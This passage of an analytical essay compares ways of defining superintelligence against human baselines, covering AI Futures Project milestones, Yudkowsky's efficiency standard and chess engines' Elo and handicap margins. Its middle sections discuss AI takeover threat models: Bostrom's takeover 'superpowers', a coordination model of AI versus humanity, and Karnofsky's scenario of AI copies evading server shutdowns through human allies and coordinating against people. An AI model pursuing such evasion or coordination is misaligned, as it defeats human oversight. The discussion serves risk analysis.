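### The most that people could achieve

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a fairly exact version of the best-effort reading. He calls a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time $t$. A one-hour AGI would beat them at taking exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI would beat them at founding a start-up or writing an operating system. A *(t, n)-AGI* beats any group of $n$ people who work together for time $t$. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

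If $n$ is small, "any group" of $n$ people includes the best possible group of that size. If $n$ is 8 billion, there is only one group, and how hard it is to beat depends on how well its members work together. Humanity is hardest to beat if it coordinates perfectly, because it could then give each task to the people who would do it best.

The crowd does badly against this standard. It has as many members as humanity, but none of them is above average, while the best human at a task may be more than 6 SD above average. If only a gifted mathematician can solve a problem, eight billion average attempts will all fail. The crowd could win only on huge, easy jobs where its longer hours matter.

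The team's results would be more mixed. At chess, humanity would send its world champion, who would beat any merely expert-level instance. On gaps between prime numbers, the team could put a million experts to work. Humanity doesn't have that many, and a year isn't long enough to train them. One reader of *Clarifying and predicting AGI* objected to the one-year limit because people need longer than that to learn higher mathematics from scratch or become surgeons. With ten years to prepare, a perfectly coordinated humanity could retrain millions of people, and the team might lose its advantage.

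Ngo defends the limit by saying that people can almost always divide longer projects into subtasks that don't require knowledge of the whole. This is plausible for most engineering, but less so for a proof that requires one person to understand several difficult subjects at once.

Of the three systems, the lone mind has the best chance of beating humanity's best effort on hard tasks, because adding people doesn't help if a task needs an idea that no human could have. But the lone mind would lose on tasks that are large but not hard. If it had to write an individual treatment plan for everyone on Earth within a year, it would have about four milliseconds per person. So whether it beats humanity at "most cognitive tasks" depends on how many of those tasks are hard and how many are large.

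The number of copies matters here too. Ngo mostly sets it aside, but suggests that a principled approach would be to consider what fraction of the world's computing power the AI needs. He expects that an AI that can do a task will almost always need only a negligible share. That is easy to believe of a single mind, but a crowd of copies might need most of the computers on Earth.

### A contest with humanity as it is

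In a contest, humanity's combined ability is limited by how well people actually coordinate. *Superintelligence 8*, a later post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, lists six abilities that could help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategy and technological research. Bostrom counts such an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. This baseline rises if other people get better tools, including AI systems of their own.

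Large groups also react slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the retailer Target. An employee can try to stop a shoplifter immediately, but the company may have needed months or years to develop the procedures that put the employee there. An opponent that acts within hours would face only the plans people had already made.

The team looks strongest here, because it is skilled and wastes no effort on internal disputes. The lone mind might think of a plan nobody could anticipate, but people could stop it by finding and switching off one computer. The crowd's chances depend on whether its eight billion members cooperate. If they all want different things, they are more like a second human population than a single opponent.

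### Why the baselines don't form a ladder

Each system does best on a different reading.

| System | Total work | Best effort | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd: 8 billion average instances | Beats humanity | Loses on nearly everything difficult | Depends on whether it cooperates |
| Lone mind: one copy, far beyond any genius | Far behind | Wins on hard problems, loses on large jobs | Uncertain, and easy to switch off |
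| Team: a million cooperating experts | About 1 percent of humanity's total at most | Wins in some small fields, loses to champions | The strongest of the three |

A machine can pass the highest of the three baselines (the best individual, the organisation and all of humanity) and still fail a lower one. The crowd does more work than humanity but can't beat a single champion, so it passes one version of the humanity baseline and fails the best-individual baseline. The lone mind beats every champion in the world but does about as much work as a small office.

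Humanity's best effort isn't always harder to beat than an organisation's, either. On the project where 5 percent of the steps must happen in order, 30,000 people already work at close to the maximum speed, which is 20 times one person's. Ngo's eight billion people have one year, so they would do about as much as one person could in 20 years. The 30,000 experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition have ten years, so they would do about as much as one person could in 200. On this project, Ngo's bar is a tenth as high as theirs, although it involves more than 250,000 times as many people.

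These rankings apply only while the systems stay as described. Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building something else. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he thinks fast, collective and high-quality superintelligences differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. The lone mind could earn money and rent computers for a million copies of itself. The crowd could try to design a better mind, though it is unclear how long eight billion average researchers would need.

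### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

Some people who worry about AI takeover complain that others now use "superintelligence" for systems that are better than most people at some tasks but still poor at others. They propose a new term, *overwhelming superintelligence*, for AI that is far beyond humanity as a whole, rather than dispute how others use the old one. To keep up with such an AI, people would have to change fundamentally, perhaps by increasing their own intelligence.

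Critics of the term reply that an AI needn't be smarter than humanity to overwhelm it. The outcome also depends on people's precautions. If governments and companies greatly improved their defences, an AI could stop being overwhelming without becoming any less intelligent. The term's defenders like this dependence because it is a reminder that people could make civilisation more robust as well as refrain from building such an AI. But the critics seem right that one term shouldn't describe both how intelligent an AI is and whether it could overwhelm humanity. Someone who means that an AI could take over can say "takeover-capable", another suggestion in the same debate, without referring to its intelligence.

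The debate also produced a useful remark about what to count. Humanity's total intelligence matters less in a conflict than the share of it that people can coordinate. The same is true of machines, since a million copies that never communicate aren't one opponent. As a crude model, let $H$ and $A$ be the total capability of humans and AI, and $h$ and $a$ the shares that each side can direct at the conflict. The AI side is stronger if

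$$aA > hH$$

An AI side with a tenth of humanity's total capability would be stronger than humanity if it coordinated perfectly and people could use less than a tenth of theirs. The model treats capability as a single quantity, and the example of the lone mind makes that doubtful. But the model does explain how an AI could win a contest while falling short of humanity on the other two readings.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who worked on AI strategy at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in detail that AIs with roughly human abilities could together defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. Most earlier arguments assumed an AI with abilities far beyond any human's.

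His estimate starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes $10^{30}$ basic calculations and that running a copy takes $10^{14}$ per second. Whoever trained the model could then use the same computing power to run copies for a total of

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

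That is about 300 million copies for a year, or 6 percent of the world's working-age population. If they worked around the clock, they would work about a quarter as many hours as all human workers. The estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be only 30 million. Karnofsky took his figure for the computing power each copy needs from the low end of a published forecast, to fit a scenario in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. He says the forecast's central assumptions would give more copies, but later.

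The first 300 million copies fail the total-work reading, and they would probably fail the best-effort reading too. Karnofsky expects their number to grow, because they could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. The population might quickly reach billions. He compares this with a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

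Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs could probably get around people's attempts to switch off the servers, for instance by persuading human allies to rent property and computers for them. He also doesn't think that having AI spread across many companies and governments would help much if the AIs were willing to work together against people.

The argument depends mostly on that last condition. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would to other essays. Without coordination, 300 million copies would just be a large number of new workers. But he seems right that coordinated copies could succeed with only human-level ability, since dictators have taken control of whole countries without being smarter than everyone in them. That would make the copies dangerous, but it doesn't show that they would be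 smarter than humanity on any reading that concerns the quality of their work.

### Is civilisation the intelligent thing?

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, would object to comparing single brains with civilisation. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and other people. A gifted person raised in the jungle would achieve very little, and people with very high IQs rarely solve the great problems of their time. Chollet thought that no individual could build an AI smarter than a human, though civilisation might, and concluded that such an AI couldn't build a better one alone either. It would become one more contributor to civilisation, which would go on improving at roughly its present pace.

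If this is right, passing the best individual would change very little, and only a comparison with civilisation would matter. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, disputes most of the steps. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.)

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Go. Human players built up their knowledge of it over many generations, through books, teachers and records of past games. AlphaGo Zero started with none of this knowledge and surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. So a single system can get much further than civilisation on at least some problems. Anyone who thinks this can't happen in AI design has to explain why.

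This refutes the general claim, but Go is an unusually favourable case. The rules contain everything a player needs, and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. Medicine and chip-making lack these advantages. Although AlphaGo Zero did without civilisation's knowledge of Go, it still relied on civilisation for its hardware, which a whole industry had developed.

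Yudkowsky also cites Kasparov's chess victory over the World as evidence that people "often just don't agglomerate very efficiently". He blames the slowness of speech, which limits how much one brain can pass on to another. The game supports his claim for tasks that need one coherent plan, but is weaker evidence about tasks people can divide.

His most general reply is that Chollet's argument would also rule out humans. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it doesn't follow that no brain could do much better. Chollet could answer that culture made the difference, since people 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but didn't build rockets. Culture explains the gap between ancient and modern humans well, but it doesn't explain why chimpanzees never built a comparable culture. Humans' better brains are surely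 part of the reason. Intelligence seems to need both good brains and culture, and an AI trained on human writing would start with much of the culture.

Chollet makes a stronger argument when he says that other parts of a system hold back the part that improves. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in MIRI's reply. He guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times, and that making their computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most 5 times. A fiftyfold speedup would still produce 50 years of progress in one year.

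If civilisation is the baseline, AI may count as part of it, which also brings back the problem of letting humans use any tool they can invent. The comparison makes sense only if the human side excludes the AI. Both sides should have access to existing libraries, because otherwise the test would mostly measure the difference in access.

Chollet's view may even make large numbers of AI instances look more important. Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with him that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history. But Barak adds that simulating even average humans, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would make scientific discoveries faster. A blog post, *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, points out that Chollet's argument rules out only a single superintelligent agent that appears from nowhere,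 and that a collective one might still be harmful. If civilisation is what makes people intelligent, eight billion average instances that could teach each other and build on each other's work might form their own civilisation, which could run much faster than the human one.

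## How far above the human baseline must a superintelligence be?

An author who has chosen a baseline still has to decide how far above it a machine must be. A system that solves one more problem in a thousand than the world's best mathematician has passed the best-individual baseline in mathematics, but few people would call it superintelligent for that. Some authors accept any lead, some use an adjective such as "much", some require a multiple of a gap between humans, and others require a multiple of human speed or cost.

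### Any lead, a large lead or a faster machine

Genewein and colleagues accept any reliable lead, however small. A small lead is enough because their baseline is so high. A machine that only just beats 30,000 well-coordinated experts is far ahead of any one of them. If the baseline were the best individual, the same rule would allow a superintelligence to be barely better than a machine that matches the top experts.

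A word such as "much" rules out a narrow win, but people can disagree about how large a margin it requires. For brevity, the AI Futures Project's summary describes ASI as "much better than the best humans", and a footnote gives the exact rule.

A multiple of speed is easier to define. The AI Futures Project used one for a milestone called the superhuman coder, in the forecasts published with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario about the near future of AI. This AI had to be as productive as an AI company would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. Together, the extra speed and numbers amount to 900 times the working hours. But if the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.5, 30 times as many people do only about 5.5 times as much work, so output would rise about 160-fold.

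Even a speed multiple is hard to measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) needed a figure for how much AI already speeds up programming. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in its study. Employees of the AI company Anthropic gave estimates averaging 4 in April 2026, and Kokotajlo settled on 2.

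Speed also doesn't guarantee quality, as the crowd of eight billion average instances showed. The AI Futures Project has since dropped the factors of 30, but it still limits how much computing power an AI may use to reach some of its milestones. Without a limit, an AI would qualify even if it needed every computer in the company to replace a few programmers. With the limit, an AI that could do a job only at enormous expense in 2031, but cheaply in 2035, would reach the milestone in 2035.

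### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project's current model has five main milestones, three for AI research and two for cognitive work in general. Several depend on *research taste*, the project's term for the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Required lead over the best humans |
|---|---|---|
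| Automated coder | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | None |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the company's top researcher in research taste, and do all its coding | None |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the top researcher | Twice the gap between the median and the top researcher |
| TED-AI | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None |
| ASI | Exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between the median professional and the best humans |

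For TED-AI, "virtually all cognitive tasks" is defined in terms of jobs. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, a system placed in the present-day economy would have to be able to automate 95 percent of remote-work jobs in the United States. It wouldn't have to do them all at once, but it would have to be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

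An ASI must do 95 percent of those jobs with the larger lead. Its weakest subjects therefore decide when it qualifies. AI systems are usually much better at some tasks than others, so by the time one had the required lead in the last few jobs, it would probably have a far greater lead in most of the rest. (The AI Futures Project forecasts TED-AI and ASI separately, so a larger margin would delay only the second date.)

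The superintelligent researcher and ASI follow the same rule. If $s$ is a score in standard deviations, the rule is

$$s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2\,(s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

On a scale where the median person scores zero, an AI must score at least three times as high as the best human to count as superintelligent. If the top researcher is 3.1 SD above the median, the AI must be at least 9.3 SD above it.

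### Ranking a machine among imaginary people

The AI Futures Project finds a machine's score from its rank. It asks what share $p$ of the population the machine outperforms, then finds the point on a normal curve that has the same share of people below it:

$$s = \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This formula works for a machine within the human range. One that outperforms 98 percent of researchers scores about 2.05 SD. But the formula would give an infinite score to any machine that outperforms all 1,000 researchers at a company, however much better it is.

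To tell them apart, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing endless researchers from the process that produced the real ones, for example from parallel Earths. Some of these imaginary people would be much better than anyone alive, so a machine could outperform every real researcher and still rank below a few imaginary ones. A score of 9.3 SD means about one person in 140 billion billion would do as well. If every parallel Earth trained 8 billion people as AI researchers, about one Earth in 18 billion would produce such a person.

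The machine's score of 9.3 standard deviations above average comes only from rank, whereas such scores are usually calculated from measured performance. It therefore measures how rare the machine's ability is, and estimating how much better its work would be requires a further assumption about how output is distributed. If researchers' output follows an exponential distribution, someone as rare as the machine would produce about 46 times the average. If output follows a power law with a decay rate of 3, someone equally rare would produce about 6 billion times the average.

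### Fifty times the median researcher

In its December 2025 model, the AI Futures Project assumed that a researcher at 3.1 SD has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, roughly meaning that each experiment they choose is worth 3.7 times as much. It also assumed that each further SD multiplies taste by the same factor, at least near the human range. Ignoring the upper limit that the full model places on taste, a score of $s$ gives

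$$T(s) = 3.7^{\,s/3.1}$$

At 9.3 SD, the AI would have $3.7^3$, or about 50, times as much taste as the median researcher and nearly 14 times as much as the best human researcher.

Measuring the gap in SD makes the threshold much higher. The best researcher's lead over the median is 2.7 times the median's taste. If the AI had to exceed the best researcher by twice that amount, it would need only 9.1 times the median's taste, less than a fifth of what the SD measure requires. "Twice the gap" is therefore incomplete without a scale for measuring the gap.

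The result is also sensitive to the estimate for the best human, because the rule cubes it. Lifland later raised his estimate from 3.7 to 4, the figure Kokotajlo already used, which raises the AI's required taste from about 50 times the median to 64. Halstead's estimate of 4.35 gives 82 times the median.

The bar also rises with the number of humans. The table changes only the size of the population, with the average and spread of ability held fixed. Its figures for 1,000 people come from the model, and the rest use the expected best of a random group.

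| People | Best person | Bar for the AI | Best person's taste (times the median) | AI's taste (times the median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 SD | 7.5 SD | 2.9 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 SD | 9.3 SD | 3.7 | 51 |
| 1 million | 4.9 SD | 14.7 SD | 7.9 | about 500 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 SD | 19.2 SD | 15 | about 3,300 |

If the population grows from a thousand to a million, the best human is only about twice as good, but the AI has to be ten times as good.

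Small professions tend to have weaker champions, which is awkward for a definition of ASI that covers every profession. Professions also differ in how good their ordinary members are. The AI Futures Project therefore replaces the actual median professional with an imaginary one, the median performer if everyone who took the SAT had professional training in the task, so that the population is the same for every job.

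The exact size of this population has little effect on the bar. With 2 million people, the best would be about 5 SD above the median and the bar would be at 15 SD. With 50 million, the bar would be at about 16.7 SD.

The definition of "the best human" matters more. The footnote redefines only the median professional, so the best human could be either the actual champion or the best person in the imaginary population. If the champion of a small field is only 3.2 SD above the median SAT taker with the same training, the bar is 9.6 SD under the first reading and 15 SD under the second, where the best human is the top performer among 2 million trained people. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better because it stops the size of the profession from affecting the result.

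A large margin can partly make up for a low baseline. If λ is 0.5, about 2,600 median researchers would together produce 50 times as much as one. DeepMind's 30,000 experts would produce about 173 times as much as one, so a single copy of the 9.3 SD machine would still fall short. If λ is 0.75, the experts would produce about 2,300 times as much, leaving the machine even further behind. This comparison treats taste and quantity of work as interchangeable, which is doubtful, and many copies of the machine might well outperform the experts. But it suggests that a machine that doubles the human gap wouldn't necessarily outperform an organisation.

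### Does ability keep growing outside the human range?

One reader, who had discussed the model with two of its authors, had no idea whether someone 9 SD above the median could find research ideas 50 times as good. Nobody can check, because no such person has ever existed.

One of the model's authors replied that taste grows more slowly than this at very high levels in the full model because it has a limit, and that exponential growth was only an approximation around the human range. As evidence for the approximation, the author cited a survey with 12 responses, but warned readers to take it with a "huge grain of salt".

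The author used the responses to compare how much taste grows per SD between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with how much it grows per SD between the median and the top. If every SD multiplies taste by the same factor, the ratio of these two growth rates should be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the responses referred to a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they referred to 100.

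This mildly supports the assumption within the human range. But the responses were opinions about researchers who were all at or below about 3.1 SD, a third of the way to the bar, so they give almost no information about the remaining two thirds. The reply seems to defend the model's treatment of human researchers adequately, but it doesn't answer the reader's objection to the figure of 50.

Some tasks have an obvious ceiling. The best human players of noughts and crosses already play perfectly, so no machine can play better. Weather forecasters can't measure the whole atmosphere, and small measurement errors grow as they look further ahead, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't forecast accurately beyond some point. The word "virtually" has to allow for tasks like these, as it does for experiments that have to run in real time.

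AI models are only beginning to match human experts on tests of research taste. Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched "expert humans" on tasks with verifiable answers. Such tasks could in principle show how far a machine surpasses the experts, since the answers don't depend on the experts' opinions.

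A test that uses expert opinion as the answer key can't measure how far a machine exceeds the experts. Anthropic has a benchmark of 92 pairs of research proposals, in which a model has to predict which proposal human researchers prefer. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Anthropic found 83 percent agreement. A machine with much better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

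### A standard without a number

Yudkowsky uses a property he calls *efficiency* instead of a numerical margin. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to you in a particular area if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict.

Epistemic efficiency concerns what the agent believes. A superintelligence's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star needn't be exact, but nobody should be able to tell beforehand that it will be 10 percent too high. If people could work that out, so could the superintelligence, and it would correct the estimate. Yudkowsky compares this with a large company's share price, which is often wrong even though hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10 percent change in it over the next month.

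An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its plans serve its goals at least as well as the best plan you can think of. Suppose someone predicts that an AI built only to make paperclips will follow a certain plan, and within five minutes you think of another that seems likely to make more. If the AI is efficient relative to you, the prediction is probably wrong. If the prediction is right, either your plan has a flaw you missed or the AI's plan is better than it looks.

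An agent can be efficient relative to one person but not another. Yudkowsky wrote that an ordinary chess player should regard a modern chess program as efficient, because the player will never find a move that they can recognize as a mistake. He did not think this was true for a grandmaster with hours to study the position. In his view, an agent that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every area is "almost surely superintelligent".

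The baseline can therefore be an individual, an organisation or everyone, depending on who must be unable to suggest improvements to the agent's choices. The standard also works for tasks where performance has a ceiling. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is efficient even though it has no lead over the best humans, and applying the standard doesn't require guessing what 9.3 SD would look like. Efficiency resembles the stricter standard that adding people to a machine no longer improves its results, but it concerns only improvements people can identify in advance, so a lucky guess that beats the machine doesn't count against it.

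In other respects, efficiency is very demanding. A machine might design better drugs than the whole pharmaceutical industry but always underestimate the length of a clinical trial by a fifth. Once people noticed the pattern, they could correct its schedules, so it wouldn't be efficient. But it would easily satisfy most people's idea of a superintelligence in drug design.

Yudkowsky uses the standard of efficiency to argue that corporations aren't superintelligent. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that investors had recognised for years. The mistake continued because investors couldn't profit from correcting it. This shows that corporations aren't efficient, but it rules out their being superintelligent only if a superintelligence has to be efficient.

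One commenter on Arbital argued that efficiency relative to humanity might be enough for many important consequences, but that hardly any of them require it. In the commenter's view, the economic value of AI and the problem of making it safe don't change much at the moment AI becomes better than people in every way. Someone who replied conceded that people often assume efficiency when their conclusions don't need it, but defended the concept as a short answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will make a mistake a human could easily spot.

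Efficiency seems to be a useful assumption for reasoning about an extremely capable machine, but a poor threshold for superintelligence, because a machine could transform the economy or defeat humanity while still making a few predictable errors.

Another commenter tried to prove that every superintelligence is efficient at all tasks. Suppose people could predict one of its errors. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting its own errors, so it could predict this one too and would correct it, which means the error couldn't exist. But being better overall doesn't guarantee catching every error that people can catch. A proofreader who finds 99 percent of the mistakes in a book is better than one who finds 90 percent, but may still miss one that the other would have found.

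Efficiency is easier to disprove than to confirm. If a company offered a prize for any systematic improvement on its system's decisions, a single winner would show that the system wasn't efficient relative to the public, while a year without one would show only that nobody who tried had found an improvement.

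## How far above the best humans are chess engines?

Anyone with a phone can play against a chess *engine*, a program that chooses moves, that is far better than the best human, whereas no one has met a researcher 9 SD above the median. Chess is probably the best-documented case of a machine's margin over a human champion, because the *Elo rating* turns each player's results into one number.

### What a rating gap predicts

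If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 64 percent |
| 200 | 76 percent |
| 400 | 91 percent |
| 800 | 99 percent |

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, so an expected score of 76 percent over 100 games could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

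A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a player with an 800-point lead is expected to score a hundred times as much.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would not change any prediction.

### Two pools that hardly ever meet

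Magnus Carlsen reached a rating of 2882 in May 2014, the highest any human has had. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) suggests that this record is probably higher than it would have been without engines, because top players learn from them. Carlsen was still first in December 2026, but his rating had fallen to 2804. Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026) puts Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura just behind him, both at 2792.

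Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, tops most rating lists. Its newest version, Stockfish 19, dates from September 2026, but more lists include Stockfish 18, and their ratings for it vary widely.

| List | What the engines play | Rating of Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| CEGT, February 2026 | Ordinary chess | 3612 |
| Pohl, November 2026 | Ordinary chess from unbalanced openings | 3875 |
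| CCRL, September 2026 | Chess324, which shuffles some of the starting pieces | 3829 |
| CCRL, September 2026 | Fischer random, which shuffles the whole back row | 4093 |

The figures come from Schüle (2026), *CEGT*; Pohl (2026), *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*; and Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. Stockfish was rated about 3650 on the CCRL's main list, which covers ordinary chess, in November 2026.

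The lists use different computers, time limits, openings and opponents, but the main problem is that each needs a starting point. Pohl fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the other ratings from that. He thinks no engine has had a realistic human rating since engines became superhuman, so he calls his numbers "Celo", short for computer Elo.

Even gaps between engines vary from test to test. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, while the difference was 30 in Pohl's games.

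Engines and people would have to play each other regularly to be rated on one scale. The Swedish Chess Computer Association calibrated its rating list against human players in 2000, but serious matches between engines and people without a handicap have become rare because the engine is almost certain to win.

Taken at face value, the ratings give very different gaps depending on the list. On Schüle's figure, Stockfish 18 is 730 points above Carlsen's peak, and Carlsen could expect about one draw in 34 games if he lost all the others. On Pohl's figure, the gap is 993 points, and he could expect about one draw in 150.

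A long match wouldn't easily settle this. If Carlsen lost all 100 games of a match, the formula would imply an infinite gap, but one could reasonably conclude only that the true gap is probably above about 600 points. Confirming a gap of 1,000 would take many hundreds of games.

### A lead twice the champion's

Ratings can still give a rough feel for the AI Futures Project's rule that an ASI must exceed the best human by twice the best human's lead over the median professional. Suppose the median grandmaster has a rating of 2500, which is also the level a player has to reach to earn the title. The bar for a machine would then be

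$$2882 + 2 \times (2882 - 2500) = 3646$$

or about 3650. At his peak, Carlsen would have expected to score 90 percent against the median grandmaster. The machine would expect nearly 99 percent against him.

Stockfish 18 falls just short of this bar on Schüle's list, exceeds it by more than 200 points on Pohl's, and almost exactly meets it on the CCRL's main list. So the lead of today's engines is close to this bar, but we can't tell from these lists whether it is above or below it.

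The bar also depends heavily on which ratings are used. With Carlsen's current rating of 2804 instead of his peak, it falls to 3412, and Stockfish exceeds it on every list. With his peak rating and a median professional rated 2000 instead of 2500, it rises to 4646, far above any of these engines. A rating of 2000 is plausible because the AI Futures Project's median professional is an ordinary SAT taker with training, who might never come close to becoming a grandmaster.

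This is only an illustration, because the rule uses SD rather than rating points. The two would give the same bar if grandmasters' ratings followed a normal curve. The ratings probably don't, because the title requirement excludes nearly everyone who never reached 2500, which leaves many players near that level and a long tail above it.

### Starting without a knight

A *handicap*, called "odds" in chess, can measure how much stronger one side is even when that side would otherwise win every game. The engine starts without one of its pieces, and the organisers can increase the handicap until the human begins to win or draw games. A knight is usually counted as worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

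Most recent matches of this kind have used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a neural network. In *GM David Navara*, Sadler (2024) links one of the early matches, played against the Czech grandmaster in March 2024, to a Leela feature called contempt. Roughly, this setting makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. It avoids simple positions, where a player with an extra piece could trade everything off and win.

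In December 2024, the American grandmaster Awonder Liang played Leela at knight odds. According to Larry Kaufman's *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, the first side to win six games would win the match, and Liang could ask for a different time limit after every pair of games. He began with ten minutes per game plus five seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), which announces a later match, reports that Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six. He lost all six in the ten fastest games, which allowed three minutes plus two seconds per move.

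Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura has played Leela at three different handicaps. The last column of the table shows the rating gap that would produce the same score without a handicap, calculated with the Elo formula.

| Player | Engine starts without | Speed | Human's score | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | Knight | Slower games | 2.5 out of 4 | Liang ahead by 89 |
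| Liang | Knight | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 2 out of 10 | Leela ahead by 241 |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes each) | 2 out of 16 | Leela ahead by 338 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 4.5 out of 14 | Leela ahead by 130 |
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Drawn match | None |

Nakamura, one of the three highest-rated players in the world, lost a blitz match to Leela despite starting with an extra rook and having White, and so the first move, in eight of the fourteen games. Kaufman reports that Nakamura expected the change from a knight to a rook to help him more than it did. Leela was running on better hardware by then, though, so the comparison probably understates what the extra material was worth. In 2014, Nakamura had lost a two-game match to Stockfish with an extra pawn.

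Liang's results suggest that much of the engine's margin depends on the time limit. He played only four slower games but lost none of them, and the Leela Chess Zero project concluded that even strong players need longer games to stay competitive at knight odds. Nakamura's match doesn't show that an engine could give him a rook in a game lasting several hours.

At a tournament in Jerusalem, several people played against Leela, which started each game without a rook, a knight or both knights. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) compares their moves with Stockfish's choices, using the accuracy score of the chess website Lichess. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage until a serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, then won as the opponent made further small errors.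 The 97 percent figure may exaggerate how well a human has to play, because good moves are often easy to find for a player who is already winning easily.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes two further attempts to find a fair handicap. In the first, Leela starts without its queen and the opponent starts without a knight, which leaves Leela down by the equivalent of about six pawns. The project offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 who could finish 30 consecutive games with more wins than losses. In the second, Leela starts without either knight, also a handicap of about six pawns.

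Material is a more concrete measure than rating points because it doesn't depend on where a rating list starts. It also indicates how far the best humans are from perfect play in blitz. A perfect player with an extra rook would almost certainly win every time, so when Nakamura loses with one, his mistakes must have outweighed the rook. But Leela uses special networks for these games, and part of the margin comes from skill at setting problems for humans rather than strength at ordinary chess.

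### Thinking time

Engines play better when they have longer to search, so an engine's rating applies to a program running on a particular computer with a particular time limit. Stockfish's developers estimated in 2020 that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds for a game in which the champion had two hours.

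A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings. In July 2020, the best engine on the Swedish list was rated 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record. If both figures were right, each doubling of the time would add about 68 points on average. This estimate is very rough, because the developers were estimating rather than reporting a match and the Swedish list had drifted away from human play by then. Each doubling probably also adds less as the time gets longer, because engines that make fewer mistakes draw more games.

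Better software lets a chess engine produce analysis of the same quality in less time. According to its developers, Stockfish 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 at about the same quality. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares the contributions of hardware and software by playing an old version of Stockfish against a much newer one at various time limits. It attributes 189 points of the progress to extra computing power, which is 30 to 50 percent of the total, depending on how the total is estimated, and the rest to better algorithms. The author warns that this result may hold only for fast games.

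People also play better with more time, as Liang's results suggest and as the World team showed when it had a day per move against Kasparov. A claim that an engine is better than the best human at chess should therefore specify how long each side may think. An engine that is hundreds of rating points ahead of the champion with an hour per game may lose with only a few milliseconds.

### Fifty years to pass the champion

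AI Impacts estimates that chess engines took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to above the best human. The starting point, a 1957 program rated around 800, is the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to have given a source.

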